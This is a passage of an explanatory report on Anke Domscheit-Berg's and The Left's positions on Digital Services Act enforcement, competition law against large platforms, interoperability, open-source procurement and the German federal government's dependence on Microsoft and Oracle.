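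The other change concerns fines for running a complaints procedure badly. The 2017 bill would have stopped the authorities from imposing them on networks. In 2024 The Left voted to make them easier to impose, and counted the new rules among the improvements. The best defence of this change is that the DSA requires decisions to be careful and not arbitrary, as well as prompt, so a platform that deletes everything it receives a complaint about breaks the rule, as does one that ignores complaints. Ehrig made this argument at the hearing, describing careful review as a protection against the removal of lawful posts.

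The DSA's duty of care works only if the authorities fine careless deletion. Unlike the NetzDG, the DSA states this duty explicitly, which makes such a fine easier to justify, but an office with 15 people would have had little time to look for cases. The Left's complaint about staffing was therefore also relevant to free speech, although the party did not present it that way.

### How much the delay held up enforcement

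The delay mattered less for the largest platforms than the debate suggested. The Commission had already opened proceedings against X and TikTok, and Müller told the committee that his agency was supporting the Commission without waiting for the law. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the state media authorities also searched for hatred and incitement online, especially against Jews, and by February they had reported 954 cases to the Commission. Schmid said the other 26 member states had together reported 81.

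The agency could not act in its own right. Müller attended the first meeting of the European board that week as a guest. AlgorithmWatch had sent in its first request for platform data on the day the DSA took full effect, and Spielkamp praised the agency's quick response, but the agency had no legal mandate to handle the request. Dirk Freytag of BVDW, another digital industry association, said that smaller companies had no official contact who could tell them what the rules required, and that gutefrage.net had stopped developing its own software while it prepared for them. Müller doubted that the DSA made this necessary.

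A week before the vote, the digital committee had questioned representatives of X by video. According to Armand Zorn of the SPD, they said X had twelve moderators who spoke Arabic and one who spoke Hebrew, while the war in Gaza was producing a great deal of disinformation. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU complained that none of them spoke German. X is a very large platform under the DSA, so even a fully staffed German coordinator would have had to leave the main decisions about it to the Commission.

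Domscheit-Berg had also asked Spielkamp what researchers needed apart from money. He named access to the platforms' data, in real time and in a standard format. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay 120 million euros, in part because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

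## What did Domscheit-Berg think would limit the power of large platform and AI companies?

The DSA governs how platforms treat their users but does not address their market power. To limit that power, Domscheit-Berg supported stricter competition law, mandatory interoperability and, as a last resort, breaking up companies. She also wanted the federal government to depend less on a few large suppliers and to use more open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and share. She signed written questions on this subject from 2019 to 2025.

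The competition proposals come from *Wettbewerbsrecht 4.0* (Meiser, De Masi and colleagues, 2020), a party motion dated 27 October 2020. Domscheit-Berg signed it with 20 other named members of The Left, so it shows what she supported but not which parts she wrote. The written questions from 2023 onwards list her first and are better evidence of her own priorities. These sources do not show her view of the DMA, because the motion came seven weeks before the Commission proposed that regulation and her 2023 and 2024 questions on federal software do not mention it.

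### Competition rules

The motion responded to a government bill to reform German competition law. The bill's main provision, section 19a, covers companies so important across several markets that the ordinary rules on dominance do not address their position. It was meant to let the authorities step in early and to speed up proceedings, according to an economics ministry report that the Bundestag published in April 2026. Once the Federal Cartel Office has decided that a company holds such a position, it can forbid particular practices, such as favouring the company's own services.

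The Left thought this too cumbersome and objected that the office could choose whether to act. It wanted section 19a to be an outright ban. Suppose a search company always lists its own price-comparison service first. Under the government's version, it could continue until the Cartel Office ordered it to stop, whereas under a ban it would break the law from the first day. The DMA later took much the same approach with its fixed list of duties for gatekeepers. Dröge, von Notz and colleagues (2020) proposed the same idea on behalf of the Greens in *Internetgiganten zähmen*, in the same week as The Left.

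The Left made two further demands that went beyond section 19a. It suggested lowering the market share at which German law presumes dominance from 40 percent to 20 percent, to make dominance easier to prove. It also wanted the most powerful companies to report every acquisition in Germany, so that the Cartel Office could stop them from buying young competitors before these became a threat.

The industry association Bitkom (2021) thought that even the government's milder reform went too far. Its board member Susanne Dehmel warned that companies would hesitate to invest in data-driven products if they then had to share the resulting knowledge with competitors. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Section 19a, which covers only a handful of very large companies. But other parts of the reform gave competitors rights to data held by much smaller companies, and the governing parties conceded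 that many businesses saw considerable legal uncertainty there. The Left's 20 percent threshold would have made the problem worse, because up to five companies in one market could each have been presumed dominant, including European ones that compete with the American platforms.

In January 2021 the economics committee rejected The Left's motion. Only The Left voted for it, and the Greens abstained. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2021), The Left abstained on the reform itself but voted with CDU/CSU and SPD for an accompanying resolution that called on EU legislators to leave room for national rules in the DMA. This party vote concerned one aspect of the regulation and does not show what Domscheit-Berg thought of the rest.

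### Break-ups

Under the motion, the Cartel Office could have broken up a company with an overwhelming position across markets without first proving abuse. The DMA allows break-ups only after systematic breaches. Meiser and colleagues argued that bans on abuse could no longer undo the existing concentration. They pointed out that the FDP had drafted a break-up law in 2010 and that the French and German governments had called for European rules on the matter in 2019.

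They did not explain when a company would qualify or how to divide it. The Greens' motion was more careful, requiring that the dominance be long-standing and harmful, that competition in the market be technically and economically possible, and that the authorities not have cleared the business in question under merger control in the previous five years.

A social network is useful because other people are on it, so if an authority split one in two, users would probably drift towards the larger half. Making a company sell a separate service, such as a messenger owned by a social network company, avoids this problem but leaves each service as dominant in its own market as before. Break-ups therefore need interoperability to work well, and the motion asked for both. In 2023, Germany adopted a power to break up companies without proof of abuse, as a last resort where an inquiry finds a serious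 and lasting disturbance of competition.

### Interoperability

The Left called interoperability the minimum condition for people to communicate directly across different messengers and social networks and to switch between them. Its proposal would have required dominant companies to offer open interfaces that small providers and newcomers could use, and penalized companies that refused. This is wider than the DMA's duty for messengers, which covers only basic functions, according to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*.

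The main objection concerns privacy. If someone on WhatsApp writes to a friend who uses a small messenger, a second company handles the message and can learn who writes to whom and when. The consumer association vzbv supported the new duty but argued in *Interoperability for WhatsApp & Co is on the way* (2023) that it would work only if the Commission set a technical framework for data protection and security. The Left's motion likewise required providers to make their connections safe for personal data, and the DMA obliges gatekeepers to preserve end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Encryption does not hide who is in contact with whom, so users still have to trust the second provider.

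The Bundesnetzagentur also pointed out that connected services have to become more alike, which leaves less room for new features. This is less of a problem when only the dominant company has a duty to connect, as in both the motion and the DMA, because a small messenger can decide that connecting is not worth the compromise.

Experience so far suggests that a right to connect does little by itself. In *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing*, an opinion piece for the online retailer Galaxus, Lee (2026) called the opening of WhatsApp useless in its current form. He cited a Federal Network Agency figure that 93 percent of Germans use WhatsApp. With so many people already on WhatsApp, few have a reason to install another messenger, and a newcomer has to persuade people to install its app before the connection is of any use to them.

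### Open-source software and public alternatives

Domscheit-Berg's other approach was to use the state's purchases. In early 2019 she and her colleague Victor Perli asked the government about preventing digital monopolies through free (open-source) software. The Bundestag's *Verhinderung von digitalen Monopolen durch verstärkte Nutzung freier Software* (2019) prints their argument with the government's answer. They argued that a customer who depends on a closed program has to accept its maker's price, because only the maker can maintain and develop it, whereas any competent company can maintain an open program. They also argued that closed file formats make it risky for an office to change supplier, because a competing program may not read its old documents properly.

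The government replied that procurement law did not allow it to prefer open source in public tenders. It also said that a general requirement for reusable code would often breach the duty to spend sparingly, because an authority should buy only the rights it needs for its own task.

This second point is weaker than it looks, because if one agency pays a tenth more for code that four others can then use, the state as a whole saves money, even though the first agency's accounts show only the extra cost. The legal objection did not last either. By December 2023 the government was citing its own draft law on online public services, which gave open source priority in the software used to provide them. openDesk's *Positionspapier Vergaberecht*, a position paper on procurement law, also argues that such a priority is necessary and lawful.

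In November 2023, Domscheit-Berg, Gohlke and colleagues wrote in *Die Bedeutung von Open Source Software im Bund* that software developed with tax money should in principle be open source, a rule that campaigners call "Public Money, Public Code". They welcomed the coalition's promise to commission software this way. They asked for measurable targets and a list of all development contracts, and asked what the consequences would be if authorities ignored the promise. They also asked about a law to give open source priority, which Schleswig-Holstein, Thuringia and Bavaria already had in some form.

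The government named no percentage target in reply. It classified the list of contracts as restricted, saying that so much detail could harm Germany's security. *Viel Public Money wenig Public Code* (2025), slides from the free software conference FrOSCon, later reported that authorities had commissioned 196 of 968 contracts as open source, or about 20 percent, and had published the code of 74. The 20 percent is well above the 0.5 percent that Domscheit-Berg mentioned to heise online, probably because the two figures cover different contracts or periods, but by either figure open source is far from the general rule.

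The government had already begun building the public alternative. At the end of 2022 it founded ZenDiS, a state-owned company for digital sovereignty, the state's ability to control the technology it relies on. ZenDiS was to take over openDesk, an office suite with e-mail, video calls and file storage built from existing open-source programs. Domscheit-Berg asked when a quarter of federal office workplaces would use open-source software of this kind. The reply, in the Bundestag's *The importance of open source software in the Federal Government* (2023), was that this was not yet foreseeable, though a broad introduction was to begin in 2025 (unofficial translation).

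heise online's *Federal government ties itself to US corporations with large funds* describes the practical obstacle. The American products are so far ahead that a switch would at first mean losing functions, and ZenDiS had only nine employees to close the gap. But this is partly a result of how little the government invested. ZenDiS received 19 million euros for 2024, according to a netzpolitik.org article reposted on a mailing list of the FSFE, the Free Software Foundation Europe. The federal administration had spent about ten times as much on Microsoft alone the year before.

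### The state's dependence on Microsoft and Oracle

Domscheit-Berg is a former lobbyist for Microsoft, one of these suppliers. *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (Domscheit-Berg, Hahn and colleagues, August 2024) put federal spending on Microsoft services and licences at 74 million euros in 2017 and 198 million in 2023. Spending reached 204.5 million in 2024, according to a later question from The Left in the Bundestag's *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen*.

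Total federal spending on licences and IT services rose from 771 million euros in 2022 to over 1.2 billion in 2023, according to *Germany*, a heise online article on licence costs. Microsoft's share of that was about a sixth.

The framework contracts, which set the terms on which authorities can order over several years, are much larger. The two for Microsoft products were worth about 1.28 billion euros and ran until May 2025, while those with the database company Oracle came to almost 4.8 billion and run until 2030. Domscheit-Berg called the sum "obscenely high", according to the American technology site Thurrott, citing a report by the German broadcaster ZDF. The German technology site Basic Thinking (2023) reported that the ten largest federal IT framework contracts totalled 13.6 billion euros, of which about 1.2 billion went to German companies. Domscheit-Berg said this contradicted the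 coalition's aim of greater independence from American corporations.

Authorities do not have to spend the full value of these framework contracts. By December 2023 they had used about 45 percent of the Microsoft contracts, which had roughly a year and a half left to run. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much the government was prepared to spend with one supplier than of how much it had paid.

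The government's answers conceded that federal dependence on individual suppliers had continued since a study warned of it in 2019, and that nobody had analysed whether the countermeasures were reducing it. The government did not plan to extend the Microsoft contracts, but it expected to survey the authorities' needs and then probably sign a new contract. It ruled out a complete switch from Microsoft Office to open source on the model of Schleswig-Holstein.

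By 2024 Domscheit-Berg was more worried about the cloud, where customers run programs on a supplier's computers instead of their own. The government was considering the Delos Cloud, which a subsidiary of the German software company SAP would operate with Microsoft's technology. Supporters see this as a compromise that offers familiar programs under German control, but Domscheit-Berg and colleagues suspected a new form of dependence. Older versions of Office that run on an authority's own machines were about to lose support, and the subscription version needs a cloud built on Microsoft's platform. An authority that wanted to keep using Office might therefore have to accept the cloud too.

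They also probed whether German operation would give real control. They asked if updates would arrive over a direct link to Microsoft's network, and how a reseller that could not read a program's code could promise that it contained no hidden functions. They also asked whether Chancellor Olaf Scholz had promoted Delos to the heads of the state governments in June 2024. In *Digitale Souveränität und Nutzung von Open Source bei Clouds der Bundesverwaltung*, Domscheit-Berg, Hahn and colleagues (2025) raised more than 40 lobby meetings about the Delos Cloud. This was in February 2025, a few weeks before Domscheit-Berg left the Bundestag.

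The Left continued to ask questions after Domscheit-Berg left the Bundestag. In March 2026, it complained in a question published by the Bundestag that little was known about what had replaced the Microsoft contracts. It warned that Microsoft could more or less dictate its prices and paralyse the administration by withholding updates.

### AI companies and the enforcement of the DMA

The motion of 2020 and the questions of 2023 and 2024 contain no separate proposal for AI companies. They do not cover who controls training data or AI models, and mention computing power only as something the state rents. Domscheit-Berg also signed The Left's motion for sustainable and socially just rules in the EU's AI regulation, but its title does not mention market power. Some of the general remedies would still have affected AI. For example, the duty to report every acquisition would have covered a large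 platform's purchase of an AI start-up, though perhaps not an investment that left the start-up formally independent.

The DMA has a similar gap. Its list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models or chatbots. It can apply to an AI function inside a service that the Commission has already designated, such as a search engine. The Commission designated no cloud services in its first round in 2023, partly because the thresholds count monthly users, which suits consumer services better than computing power sold to companies. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should still count as gatekeepers for their cloud services.

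That April, the Commission had issued its first fines under the DMA. It fined Apple 500 million euros for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data. Each fine was well under 1 percent of the company's yearly turnover, far below the maximum. The resolution that The Left supported in 2021 had already expressed doubt about whether fines change the behaviour of companies with so much money.
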